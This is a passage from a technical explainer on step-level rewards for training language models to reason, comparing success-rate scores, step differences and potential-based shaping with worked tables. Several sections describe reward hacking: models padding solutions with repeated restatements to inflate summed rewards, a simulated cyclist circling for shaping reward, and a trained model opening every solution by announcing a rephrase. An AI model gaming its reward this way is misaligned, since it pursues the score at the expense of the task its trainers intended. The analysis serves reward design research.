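The ratio has no such ceiling, so a small gain from a low rate can score higher than a large gain from a higher one. A step that moves the rate from 0.02 to 0.04 has a ratio of 2, while a step that moves it from 0.50 to 0.95 has a ratio of 1.9. With 16 rollouts per prefix, going from one success to two is enough to double the estimated rate. The ratio also penalizes the same fall more when the starting rate is low. A fall of 0.10 gives a ratio of 0.89 from a rate of 0.90, but 0.50 from a rate of 0.20. This is defensible, since the second fall removes half of the model's remaining chance of success.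 But low rates are also where a small batch of rollouts gives the least reliable ratio, and after an estimate of zero the ratio is undefined. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by setting every estimate after the first zero to zero as well, which means that a later repair gets no credit.

### Same prefix, different prefixes

The scores disagree so much in the table because its six steps start from different prefixes. For steps from the same prefix they produce the same ranking. Call the success rate at that prefix c, and let a candidate next step lead to a success rate of p. The four scores are:

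p,  p − c,  p / c,  (1 + α)p − αc

All of these scores increase with p, and c is the same for every candidate, so a program that samples eight possible next lines from one prefix and keeps the best will keep the same line whichever score it uses. The exception is a mixed score whose difference comes from a second model, because that model may order the candidates differently.

The same cancellation occurs in an idealised form of training. Setlur and colleagues analyse an update that multiplies the probability of every possible step by exp(γ × score), where γ is a small learning rate, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Subtracting c from every score divides every factor by exp(γc). The rescaling removes this common divisor, so, as they note, the update is the same whether it uses scores or differences.

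Training samples only some of the possible steps, and most prefixes come up only once. If the slip is the only step sampled at its prefix, its absolute score of 0.20 makes it more likely, while its step difference of −0.40 makes it less likely. Over many samples, the two scores give the same policy gradient on average, though updates from the absolute score are noisier. The averages match because the scores differ only by a baseline, the success rate at the prefix, which doesn't depend on the step chosen.

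Even when success rates and differences in success rate rank steps the same way, applying the same threshold to both can select different steps. Suppose a prefix has a success rate of 0.60, and one step from it leads to 0.55 while another leads to 0.65. Both steps pass a rule that requires a success rate above zero, but only the step to 0.65 passes a rule that requires a positive difference.

Comparisons across prefixes are common. A program makes them whenever it labels a dataset of steps from many problems, looks for the decisive step within one solution, or runs a beam search.

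### A beam search with room for two

Setlur and colleagues illustrate the problem with a beam of two prefixes and three sampled next steps from each. One step from the first prefix lowers the chance of success by 0.05, and one from the second raises it by 0.20. Ranking by absolute score keeps the step that lowers the chance of success and drops the one that raises it, so the second prefix disappears from the search.

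The table gives illustrative success rates that produce this outcome. Only the changes of −0.05 for step B and +0.20 for step D come from the original example.

| Step | Starts from | Rate before | Rate after | Step difference | Mixed score, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First prefix | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.10 | 0.90 |
| B | First prefix | 0.70 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.60 |
| C | First prefix | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.50 |
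| D | Second prefix | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 | 0.70 |
| E | Second prefix | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| F | Second prefix | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.10 |

The absolute score keeps steps A and B, while the step difference and the mixed score with α = 1 both keep D and A. The mixed score ranks D above B when α is above 0.6.

Dropping D may not be a mistake. Suppose the program stops searching at this point and finishes one solution from each prefix it kept. If the two attempts fail independently, at least one succeeds with probability 0.93 from A and B, and with probability 0.90 from A and D. The 0.20 that step D gained doesn't change this, because an exact success rate already accounts for everything about the prefix that matters for an ordinary continuation.

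Keeping D therefore needs another justification. A and B share every step but the last, so a hidden mistake in those steps, or a predictor that overrates the first prefix, would make both bad choices. The search will also keep choosing among sampled steps, whereas the success rate describes a model that continues without choosing. A prefix from which some steps gain 0.20 may offer better options than its average suggests. Setlur and colleagues make the argument in terms of exploration, and they grant that ranking by success rate does no harm on some problems and is least likely to do harm when the beam is unlimited.

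Ranking by the difference alone would be worse, because it would prefer a step that raises the success rate from 0.01 to 0.25 over one that raises it from 0.80 to 0.95. The search therefore uses a score that combines the success rate and the difference. The measured benefit of this score depends a good deal on which model serves as the prover.

Xi and colleagues bring the difference in at an earlier point. They train a model to predict the success rate, which they call *promise*. The training loss has a second term that penalises the model when its predicted change across a step, called *progress*, misses the labelled change:

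loss = (error in the rate)² / 2 + β × (error in the change)²

Beam search then ranks actions by the trained model's output, which still estimates the absolute score. The extra term makes neighbouring predictions more consistent but does not change the ranking rule. With Qwen2.5-3B as the agent and the widest beam tested, success on a web-shopping task rose from 54.5% for a model trained on promise alone to 76.0% for one trained with the extra term as well. It rose from 44.3% to 56.7% on a text-based crafting game, and from 89.1% to 89.8% on a grid-world game, where there was little room to improve. Some of the benefit may come from the labels, which AgentPRM derives from its own successive predictions, whereas earlier methods used rollouts.

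### Unproductive for which model?

Whether a step is unproductive depends on the policy whose success rate the experimenter measures. The remark that an unknown must be even might raise a weak model's success rate from 0.10 to 0.40 and leave a strong model's at 0.99, because the strong model would have derived it anyway. Setlur and colleagues point out that a very capable prover succeeds both before and after a restatement of the question. But it also succeeds before and after most useful steps, so the difference is near zero for almost all of them. The difference is also zero at every step for a model that always fails.

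Because of this dependence, a restatement can also help. A small model that rewrites a wordy problem as a list of known quantities may well become more likely to solve it, and the list then has a positive difference in success rate. After further training, the same model may no longer need the list.

Defining progress without reference to any model avoids this dependence. *ProgRM* (2025), which trains agents to operate graphical user interfaces, extracts the key steps of a task from successful runs and assigns each a progress value based on its position in the sequence. Every other step gets the value of the last key step before it, so its gain is zero whichever model wrote it. However, progress is then no longer a probability of success, and a step outside the sequence gets no credit even if it changes the agent's chance of success.

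### Turning scores into good and bad labels

Many systems don't use these scores directly. They apply a threshold, label each step good or bad, and train a model on the labels. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STEPWISER*, compared three such rules. They had Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters solve 40,000 mathematics problems in self-contained passages, about six or seven per solution, and sampled 16 rollouts from the end of each passage. Labelling with the larger model took about 14 days on eight A100 processors. The rules call a step good under these conditions:

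- Absolute: p̂_k > 0
- Mixed: p̂_k + α × (q̂_k − q̂_(k−1)) > 0
- Ratio: p̂_k / p̂_(k−1) > γ

In the mixed rule, q̂ = 1 − (1 − p̂)^4 is the success rate of a prover that gets four tries and succeeds if any of them is correct. Xiong and colleagues tuned the settings by training simple classifiers and chose α = 0.4 and γ = 0.8 for the small model and α = 0.8 and γ = 0.7 for the large one.

The ratio and mixed rules are meant to separate steps that the absolute rule treats alike, such as one that raises the success rate from 10% to 50% and one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. At the chosen settings, they also accept both steps. The ratios are 5 and 0.92, both above the threshold, and the mixed score of the step that lowers the rate to 55% is about 0.54, well above zero. The two rules can catch large falls. In the six-step example, the slip from 0.60 to 0.20 passes the absolute rule 97% of the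 time with 16 rollouts. Its true ratio of 0.33 fails at both thresholds. Its mixed score is −0.11 with α = 0.8, which makes it bad, and +0.05 with α = 0.4, which makes it good.

Xiong and colleagues trained two kinds of judge on each set of labels. A *classifier* outputs a verdict directly, and a *reasoning judge*, which they trained by reinforcement learning, writes an analysis first. They tested the judges in three ways. The first test, ProcessBench, measures error detection on solutions in which people have marked the first mistake. Its score is the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on solutions with right answers and its accuracy on solutions with wrong ones. In the search test, the model rewrites any passage that the judge rejects, up to five times. In the data-selection test, the judge picks the best of several correct solutions for further training. All figures in the table are percentages.

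| Test | Solver | Judge | Absolute | Mixed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error detection | 1.5B | Classifier | 27.2 | 29.2 | 24.1 |
| Error detection | 1.5B | Reasoning | 36.1 | 34.8 | 36.2 |
| Error detection | 7B | Classifier | 38.9 | 39.7 | 35.7 |
| Error detection | 7B | Reasoning | 53.8 | 61.9 | 60.5 |
| Search (31.2 without a judge) | 1.5B | Classifier | 33.4 | 33.5 | 35.2 |
| Search (31.2 without a judge) | 1.5B | Reasoning | 35.6 | 36.7 | 36.9 |
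| Search (57.4 without a judge) | 7B | Classifier | 59.6 | 61.5 | 61.3 |
| Search (57.4 without a judge) | 7B | Reasoning | 61.9 | 63.2 | 63.3 |
| Data selection (60.9 by outcome only) | 7B | Classifier | 61.8 | 61.7 | 61.9 |
| Data selection (60.9 by outcome only) | 7B | Reasoning | 62.5 | 63.0 | 62.9 |

In tests by Xiong and colleagues, labels based on relative progress usually yielded better judges than absolute labels, though less consistently than the paper concludes. For search and data selection, the two relative rules, mixed and ratio, beat the absolute rule in 11 of 12 comparisons, by at most 1.9 points. For error detection, they won only five of eight, and the ratio rule gave the worst classifier at both sizes. The only large gap was for the 7B reasoning judge, which gained more than six points with either relative rule. In most of these tests, the kind of judge mattered more than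 the labelling rule.

The rules being compared also differ in strictness. The absolute rule is the lenient hard label, and with the small model it labeled 70.2% of steps good, compared with 56.5% for the ratio rule. Xiong and colleagues tuned the relative rules but left the absolute threshold at zero, so some of the gain may come from stricter labels rather than from using the change in success rate. Stricter absolute labels don't always help, however, since Zhang and colleagues got worse results when they raised that threshold.

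Zhao and colleagues tested the plain step difference as well, on labels from 32 to 128 rollouts per step. They trained a 7B reasoning judge on each version and measured error detection on ProcessBench:

| A step is good if | Score |
|---|---|
| Success rate above 0 | 73.2 |
| Difference at least −0.1 | 74.1 |
| Difference at least −0.3 | 74.1 |
| Difference at least −0.5 | 74.3 |
| Ratio at least 0.1 | 73.5 |
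| Ratio at least 0.5 | 73.5 |
| Ratio at least 0.8 | 75.2 |
| Ratio at least 1.0 | 72.3 |

The original idea was that a good step should be both correct and beneficial, meaning that it makes the answer easier to reach. But the strictest rule, which rejects any step after which the measured success rate falls, did worst. Sampling noise explains much of this. A restatement leaves the true success rate unchanged, so the ratio of the rate after it to the rate before it is 1. With 64 rollouts at each point, the measured ratio falls below 1 about 46% of the time, but below 0.8 only about 6% of the time. The best threshold therefore accepts steps that make no difference and rejects those that clearly lower the success rate.

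The range is only three points, and data filtering may have narrowed it. Zhao and colleagues discarded every solution in which a second language model disagreed with any of the labels, about 51% of the data. Because that model judged correctness, the filter would have removed many correct steps that made no progress.

The best-performing thresholds in these two papers are all below the ratio of an idle step, so the resulting judges all learn to accept restatements. This suits a test like ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first mistake. Anyone who wants to discourage idle steps has to mark them some other way.

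### Explicit labels for idle steps

The neutral label in PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset of Lightman and colleagues, covers idle steps. Under their labelling instructions, a neutral step is appropriate, reasonable and correct, and contains only computations that are easy to verify. A positive step meets the same conditions and also progresses towards the solution. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the neutral label as covering ambiguous steps, such as one that is subtly misleading or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. The label can therefore apply both to a restatement, which leaves the success rate unchanged, and to a misleading step, which lowers it.

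In an early phase of the labelling, annotators rated several alternative next steps, and the solution continued from a randomly chosen positive one, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Nothing penalised steps that made little progress, so many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made "frustratingly slow progress". For the later phase, Lightman and colleagues generated whole solutions in advance.

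Lightman and colleagues got similar results whether they counted neutral steps as positive or negative. Their reward model chose among 1,860 solutions per problem, scoring each by the product of its step scores. It chose a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of problems when neutral steps counted as positive, and 77.4% when they counted as negative. With the lowest step score instead of the product, the figures were 77.6% and 77.8%. But this test only measures the choice between finished solutions, and a step that makes no progress has little effect on whether the final answer is right. Lightman and colleagues didn't train the solver on these scores, so the experiment doesn't show how the neutral label would work as a reward.

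Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, did put idle steps into a training reward. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, splits every solution with a correct answer into steps and gives each step one of five labels:

- *Useful* steps make real progress, for instance by choosing a strategy or applying a theorem.
- *Mechanical* steps are correct but only carry out a computation.
- *Redundant* steps repeat or re-derive something already established.
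- *Reversion* steps back out of reasoning that was correct.
- *Error* steps contain invalid reasoning, even if the final answer comes out right.

These labels divide steps differently from a success rate. The table compares them with the human labels and the step difference, based on the written definitions.

| Kind of step | Step difference | Human label in PRM800K | Label in SCOPE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
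| Restatement or repetition | Zero | Neutral, or negative if out of place | Redundant |
| True but irrelevant fact | Zero or slightly negative | Neutral | No clear class |
| Slip | Negative | Negative | Error |
| Repair of a slip | Positive | Usually none, as labelling stopped at the first mistake | Useful |
| Entering a dead end | Negative | Neutral or negative | Often useful, as a choice of strategy |
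| Doubting a correct step | Zero or negative | Neutral or negative | Reversion |
| Routine calculation | Usually small, can be large | Positive | Mechanical |

A solution with a wrong answer gets a reward of zero. For a correct one, the reward is:

reward = S × Φ × κ

S is the share of useful steps. Φ is the product of four penalties of the form 1 − λr, one for each of the other labels, where r is the share of steps with that label. The weights λ are 0.05 for mechanical, 0.20 for redundant, 0.25 for reversion and 0.40 for error. The last factor, κ = 1 / (1 + 0.5 ln(N + 1)), shrinks slowly as the number of steps N grows.

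In the six-step example, suppose the judge calls steps 1 and 4 useful, step 2 (the restatement) redundant, step 3 an error, and steps 5 and 6 mechanical. Then S = 0.333, Φ = 0.887 and κ = 0.507, and the reward is 0.150. Without the restatement it would be 0.190. So this reward penalizes an idle step, which none of the scores based on success rates did. Most of the penalty comes from S, because every step that isn't useful dilutes the useful ones. The reward would have been 0.154 if the judge had called the restatement mechanical, and 0.144 if the judge had called it an error. A necessary calculation therefore lowers the reward nearly as much as a pointless repetition, whereas the step difference for the calculation in step 5 is +0.30.

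The whole solution receives this one number, so the restatement in a correct solution gets the same credit as the steps around it. Training discourages restatements only because GRPO compares solutions to the same problem, and correct ones with less padding receive higher rewards. GRPO also rescales rewards within each group, so even small differences in reward can have a noticeable effect.

Liu and colleagues applied this reward in the second of two training stages, to a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters. The first stage rewarded correct answers to sub-questions and produced nearly all of the gain in accuracy. In the second stage, average accuracy on four mathematics and science tests rose from 65.9% to 66.4%, the share of useful steps rose from 60.7% to 64.5%, and the average length fell from 6,948 tokens to 5,815. The results seem sensitive to the balance of the formula. During the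 second stage, accuracy fell from 65.9% to 60.9% without the four penalties, and to 63.3% without the length factor, with solutions of 7,882 tokens in the latter case.

A reward like this depends on the accuracy of the judge's labels. Two experts marked about 1,250 steps as useful or not useful and agreed on 90% of them. Gemini 3 Flash, which Liu and colleagues used to evaluate the finished models, agreed with the experts' consensus on 88%. That figure doesn't cover GPT-4.1-mini, the judge that supplied the training rewards. The experts also didn't sort the steps that were not useful into the four remaining classes, so the study has no human check on the distinction between idle and harmful steps.

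## Adding step rewards over a whole solution without changing the goal

A score can rank individual steps sensibly and still work badly as a training reward, because standard reinforcement learning adds rewards up. If every step gets a reward, training favours the solutions with the highest total, and each step is credited with its return, which is its own reward plus all later ones. The table shows the returns for the six-step example, first with absolute scores as the rewards and then with step differences.

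| Step k | What the step does | Absolute score | Return from absolute scores | Step difference | Return from step differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets up the right equation | 0.60 | 4.00 | +0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | Restates the problem | 0.60 | 3.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 3 | Makes an arithmetic slip | 0.20 | 2.80 | −0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Finds and fixes the slip | 0.65 | 2.60 | +0.45 | 0.80 |
| 5 | Completes the calculation | 0.95 | 1.95 | +0.30 | 0.35 |
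| 6 | States the answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.05 | 0.05 |

The absolute scores add up to 4.00. If the model restates the problem ten more times after step 2, the success rate stays at 0.60, each copy adds another 0.60, and the total rises to 10.00 for the same answer. A model that restates the problem twenty times at the start, where the success rate is 0.40, and then writes down a wrong answer scores 8.00, twice the total of the correct solution. An extra reward of 1 for a correct answer would raise the correct solution's total only to 5.00.

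The step differences add up to 0.60, with or without the ten copies. For a solution of M steps the sum is:

(p_1 − p_0) + (p_2 − p_1) + … + (p_M − p_(M−1)) = p_M − p_0

The step rewards form a *telescoping sum*. Every intermediate success rate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the final and initial rates remain. Here the total is 1.00 − 0.40 = 0.60. A wrong answer would have given 0 − 0.40 = −0.40. Since every attempt at a problem starts from the same initial rate p_0, ranking the attempts by total gives the same order as ranking them by outcome reward.

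Adjusting absolute scores for length does not give the same protection. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* describes two common adjustments. Length normalisation divides each score by the number of steps, so the total becomes the mean score. Adding ten restatements after step 2 then lowers the total from 0.67 to 0.63, but adding them after step 5, where the success rate is 0.95, raises it to 0.84. A length penalty subtracts from each step's score. Padding still raises the total wherever the score exceeds the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this everywhere would also discourage useful steps.

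Absolute scores can also favour the wrong solution when all solutions are equally long. Suppose a model starts with a success rate of 0.50 and can take either of two routes, each two steps long:

| Route | Rate after step 1 | Rate after step 2 | Sum of absolute scores | Sum of step differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0.50 |

Route B is better because it ends in certain success. Absolute scores rank route A higher because they also count the success rate halfway through, which penalizes any approach that looks unpromising at first. With step differences, route B loses 0.20 on its first step and gains 0.70 on its second, which more than makes up for the early loss.

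### Potential-based shaping

Reinforcement learning researchers met the same problem long before language models when using *shaping*, which means adding rewards to guide a learner toward a distant goal. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward each time it rode toward the goal.

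Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. They assign a number Φ(s), the *potential*, to every state s. A move from state s to state s′ earns the extra reward

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount, a factor of at most 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. Ng and colleagues proved that with this extra reward every policy that was optimal before is still optimal, and no other policy becomes optimal. They also proved a converse: an extra reward of any other form can change the best policy, unless one assumes more about the task. For the undiscounted case, γ = 1, Klassen gives these conditions:

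- There is an end state that the learner cannot leave and that gives no further reward.
- Every policy reaches the end state with probability 1.
- The potential of the end state is zero.

Any other constant at the end state would also be safe, because it would add the same amount to every complete attempt.

The proof rests on how the extra reward changes action values. For any policy, the new action value is

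Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The subtracted term is the same for every action available in s, so the best action does not change. Since this holds for every policy, a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

For written solutions, the state is the prefix, and a natural potential is the estimated success rate. With γ = 1, the extra reward for a step is its step difference. The proof holds even if the estimate is inaccurate. A potential that gave each prefix a random number would also leave the best policy unchanged, because it subtracts on leaving a prefix what it added on entering.

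The accuracy of the potential Φ affects how fast the model learns. If Φ is the value of the best policy, the best action in every state earns a total of zero from there on and every worse action earns less, so a learner can choose well by looking one step ahead. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, shaping produces the same updates as starting with different action values set from Φ, so it changes where learning starts and leaves the goal the same.

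### Differences under any policy

Since the potential can be any function of the prefix, it can also be the success rate of a different model. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove this in the language of advantages: the advantages of any policy μ can serve as step rewards without changing which policy is best. They use the *performance difference lemma*, which Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002. If J(π) is the average outcome reward of policy π, then:

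J(π) − J(μ) = average over solutions written by π of Σ_k A^μ(s_(k−1), a_k)

Policy π writes the steps, and each advantage measures how much a step changes μ's chance of success. For written text the sum telescopes, as before, so the advantages in one solution add up to its outcome minus μ's success rate at the start. Averaging over π's solutions gives J(π) − J(μ). When the environment's replies are random, the equation for a single solution holds only on average. Since J(μ) doesn't depend on π, the policy that maximises the expected sum of μ's advantages also maximises its own success rate.

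If μ fails from every unfinished prefix, its advantages are zero until the last step, whose advantage is 1 if the answer is right. If μ succeeds from every unfinished prefix, its advantages are also zero until the last step, whose advantage is then −1 if the answer is wrong. In both cases, the advantages sum to the outcome reward, up to a constant.

In practice the advantages come from a fitted model, and theorem 6 of Jia and colleagues bounds the damage from its errors. Let ε be the model's typical (root-mean-square) error on its training data and H the number of steps. Let C measure coverage, as the largest factor by which any policy could visit some step more often than the data do. If training stops within ε_alg of the highest possible total of the fitted rewards, the resulting policy's success rate is below the best possible by at most:

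2H√C · ε + ε_alg

(The theorem as printed defines ε as the mean squared error, but its proof gives this formula only for the square root of that.)

The bound is reassuring only when the errors are tiny. With six steps, an error of 0.05 and perfect coverage (C = 1), it still allows a loss of 0.60. C is also enormous for text, because some policy always writes one particular long solution, which the data may contain once or not at all. Jia and colleagues point out, about a different training method, that when the state includes all the text so far, covering every step amounts to covering every whole solution.

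The bound has to account for errors that add up across steps when a model predicts each difference directly. It is safer to predict a success rate for each prefix and subtract neighbouring predictions. If the checked outcome replaces the prediction for the finished solution, the errors cancel along with the rates when the rewards are added, so a poor predictor can slow training but cannot change its goal.

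Absolute scores have no such guarantee. Jia and colleagues show in Theorem 7 that in some tasks, the policy that maximises the sum of Q-values falls short of the best policy by at least 1/3. Their example has two decisions, the first of which leads to position b or position c and earns nothing. At b, the good choice earns 1 and the bad choice 0. At c, the good choice earns 2/3 and the bad choice 1/2. The Q-values come from a policy μ that goes to b and always makes the bad choice.

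| Route | Q-value of first decision | Q-value of second decision | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, good choice | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b, bad choice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c, good choice | 1/2 | 2/3 | 7/6 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| c, bad choice | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Going to b has a Q-value of zero because μ would miss the reward available from b. The sum of Q-values is therefore higher for the route through c (7/6) than for the route through b (1), and the policy that maximises this sum earns 2/3 instead of 1. The advantages add up to the true reward on every route because μ earns nothing.

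This failure depends on μ's success rates being poor predictors of what a better policy could achieve. If the Q-values came from the best policy, the sums for the two good routes would be 2 and 4/3, and b would have the highest sum. More generally, when all written solutions have the same number of steps, summing the best policy's success rates ranks a best solution first, because no step can raise that policy's success rate above its starting value. But the best policy's success rates aren't available during training, and because real solutions vary in length, padding a solution with extra steps could still raise its sum.

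Jia and colleagues also analyse a method that needs no rollouts. It fits step rewards to finished solutions with known outcomes so that the rewards in each solution add up as nearly as possible to its outcome. The error in any policy's estimated success shrinks with the square root of the number of solutions and grows with H^(3/2) and √C. From this they argue that outcome feedback is statistically about as informative as step feedback, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. The coverage problem for text applies here too. The fit also constrains only the totals, so if a restatement always precedes the same calculation, rewards of +0.30 for the restatement and −0.30 for the calculation fit as well as 0 for both.

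### The same number as a weight and as a reward

Theorem 7 rules out absolute scores only as *rewards*, which the training program adds up. Training can still use a score directly as a step's weight in the policy gradient, without adding the scores together.

The absolute score p_k is a sound weight for step k, provided it is the current policy's success rate. It is then the average outcome over all the ways the policy might continue after that step, so replacing the observed outcome with p_k leaves the average gradient unchanged and removes the noise from the continuation. A restatement's weight of 0.60 is harmless because it differs from the step difference of zero only by a baseline.

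When step differences serve as rewards, the program sums them to the end of the solution, and the return from step k is:

outcome − p_(k−1)

The last column of the table for the six-step example shows these returns. The slip has a return of +0.40 only because this attempt recovered. The formula is the outcome reward minus a baseline that depends only on the prefix, so summing the differences doesn't change the goal, and on average the model learns only what it would from the outcome reward. The baseline can reduce noise, though. At a prefix with a success rate of 0.60, subtracting it reduces the mean square of the weight from 0.60 to 0.24.

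Measuring the differences under a prover policy changes only the baseline, which becomes the prover's success rate before the step. If a standard program sums these differences, the average update is still the same as with the outcome reward.

Setlur and colleagues get a new signal from a prover by crediting each difference only to its own step. With prover μ and a weight α, their objective is:

J(π) + α · Σ_k average of A^μ(s_(k−1), a_k)

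The average runs over prefixes from the old policy, meaning the model as it was before the update, and over next steps from the policy π that the update is changing. Holding the prefixes fixed means that the gradient of the second term ignores how a step affects later prefixes. The weight for step k is then their effective reward:

Q^π(s_(k−1), a_k) + α A^μ(s_(k−1), a_k)

If the prefixes also came from π, the second term would equal α(J(π) − J(μ)) by the performance difference lemma. The whole objective would then be (1 + α)J(π) minus a constant, so the prover would not affect the direction of training. The prover also doesn't affect the direction of the average update when it is the base policy itself, because the weight is then (1 + α)Q^π − αV^π, which gives 1 + α times the outcome gradient.

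Crediting each difference only to its own step gives up the guarantee. Suppose a model at some prefix can write step X, after which it succeeds with probability 0.60, or step Y, after which it succeeds with probability 0.50. The prover's success rate is 0.50 before the step and moves the other way. With α = 3, the comparison is:

| | Step X | Step Y |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy's success rate after the step | 0.60 | 0.50 |
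| Prover's success rate after the step | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Prover's step difference | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Weight with only the step's own difference added | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Average return with all later differences added too | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The base policy does better after X, but the weight is 0.50 higher for Y. Any α above 0.5 gives Y the higher weight, and Setlur and colleagues used 3.0 for their 9-billion-parameter model and 5.0 for their 2-billion-parameter model. Including the later differences puts X ahead by 0.40, which is the true gap of 0.10 multiplied by 1 + α.

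The reversal can still improve the model, because the prover's success after Y is evidence that good continuations exist there, and the base policy may learn to find them. Following the prover improves the model at this prefix if the base policy's success rate after Y rises above 0.60, and makes it worse otherwise. The result depends on the prover, and Setlur and colleagues limit how strongly its assessments may conflict with those of the base policy.

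Using the prover's absolute score instead of the difference in its score changes only the baseline. But in training with sampled steps, this led the model to start every solution by saying that it would rephrase the problem.

### Subtracting in the opposite direction

The Delta rule from *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* looks like a step difference with the subtraction reversed. With r_k for the reward model's score and K for the number of steps, the reward for step k is:

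- r_k − r_(k+1) for every step before the last two
- r_(K−1) for the second-to-last step
- 0 for the last step, where the outcome reward is enough

If the scores are the success rates from the six-step example, this gives:

| Step k | What the step does | Score r_k | Delta reward | Return, without the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets up the right equation | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 2 | Restates the problem | 0.60 | +0.40 | 0.60 |
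| 3 | Makes an arithmetic slip | 0.20 | −0.45 | 0.20 |
| 4 | Finds and fixes the slip | 0.65 | −0.30 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Completes the calculation | 0.95 | +0.95 | 0.95 |
| 6 | States the answer | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The individual rewards look wrong. The restatement earns 0.40 because a slip follows it, and the repair loses 0.30 because a still better position follows. But the training program uses the returns, and when it sums the rewards from step k onward, every later score cancels. With a weight α on the step rewards, what remains for every step except the last is:

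α r_k + outcome

So under the Delta rule, the absolute score again acts as a weight that is counted only once. The return is bounded because a score is at most 1, and ten extra restatements add nothing to the return of the steps before them. This fits the finding that training stayed stable with the rule but not with raw scores.

However, the Delta rule is not potential-based shaping and doesn't share its guarantee. A shaping reward depends only on the prefixes just before and just after a step, whereas the Delta reward for step k also subtracts r_(k+1), the score of a step the model has not yet written. Standard training leaves earlier rewards out of a step's return on the assumption that the step cannot influence them. Under the Delta rule, step k + 1 does influence the reward for step k, and r_(k+1) remains in the return of step k + 1 only because that earlier reward is left out.

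If r_k were always the current policy's exact success rate, the update would still point in the right direction. With scores from a fixed reward model, the Delta rule is closer to the method of Setlur and colleagues than it looks, given that the two subtract in opposite directions. The Delta rule uses the fixed model's score as part of the weight, while Setlur's method uses the change in that score, but for the same scores and α their average updates agree at every step except the last.

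The Delta rule can therefore also reverse a preference. With the prover's success rates as the scores for steps X and Y, the reversal again happens when α exceeds 0.5. In the experiments, the outcome reward had a coefficient of 5 and the step rewards had a coefficient of 1, which corresponds to α = 0.2, so X would stay ahead, 0.68 to 0.62. The preference would then reverse only if the reward model scored the worse step higher by more than five times the true gap in success rate.

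The same paper's Clip rule instead limits the total by giving each step the reward min(r_k − η, 0), where η is a chosen threshold. Steps scoring above the threshold get zero, and steps below it get a negative reward. Idle steps can no longer raise the total, but later steps can't offset a penalty. With η = 0.5, route B from the earlier example loses 0.20 for its unpromising first step. If the step rewards and the outcome count equally, route A scores 0.90 and route B scores 0.80, even though route B succeeds more often.

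### What breaks the cancellation

Small changes to the rewards can remove the protection that a telescoping sum gives. The simplest is to keep only positive differences, perhaps to reward progress without punishing mistakes. In the six-step example, the slip then gets zero reward and the repair earns 0.45. Each time the model repeats the slip, dropping from 0.65 to 0.20, and repairs it, it earns another 0.45, like the cyclist riding in circles. With the negative differences included, the rewards for each repeat add up to zero.

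Sampling noise makes this worse. With eight rollouts per prefix and a success rate of 0.60, discarding the negative estimates gives a restatement an average reward of about 0.10, so ten restatements earn about as much as a correct answer.

Normalising rewards step by step also changes the goal. A program may subtract the mean of all step rewards in a batch and then divide by their standard deviation. The division is harmless because it scales every total equally. The subtraction shifts every step's reward by the same amount, so a solution's total depends on how many steps it has. Suppose most attempts in a batch fail, each with its success rate falling from 0.40 to 0 over eight steps, and the mean difference is −0.05. Subtracting this mean adds 0.05 to every step, so ten restatements add 0.50 to the total before the division. Normalising each solution separately is worse because every total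 becomes zero, whether the answer is right or wrong. Absolute scores don't telescope even before normalisation, and training on normalised absolute scores also deteriorated in the experiments with the Delta rule.

A discount in the rewards has to match the one in the training objective. The course notes *Reward Shaping* state this condition for discounted problems: the potential after the step carries the same γ as the objective. With γ = 0.98, the reward for the restatement is:

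0.98 × 0.60 − 0.60 = −0.012

If training also discounts by 0.98 per step, the intermediate rates still cancel. If training doesn't discount, the charge of 0.012 remains, and the total over the solution is:

p_M − p_0 − 0.02 × (sum of the absolute scores)

The total for the six-step solution falls from 0.60 to 0.52, and with ten extra restatements it falls to 0.40. The mismatch therefore brings back the sum of absolute scores, with a small negative weight. This penalty can discourage padding, but it is poorly targeted. A useful step that ends at a success rate of 0.95 loses 0.019 just because that rate is high, while a model that has already ruined its solution can keep writing without penalty. The opposite mismatch, using plain differences in a discounted objective, rewards a model for delaying steps that will lower its success rate.

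Shaping requires the potential at the end of a solution to be zero, or at least the same for every ending. A success rate doesn't meet this requirement, because it ends at 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is harmless when a program checks the answer, because the differences in success rate then add up to a second copy of the outcome reward, minus a constant. Adding them to the outcome reward with weight α therefore multiplies the original goal by 1 + α. Setting the final potential to zero instead leaves one copy of the outcome reward.

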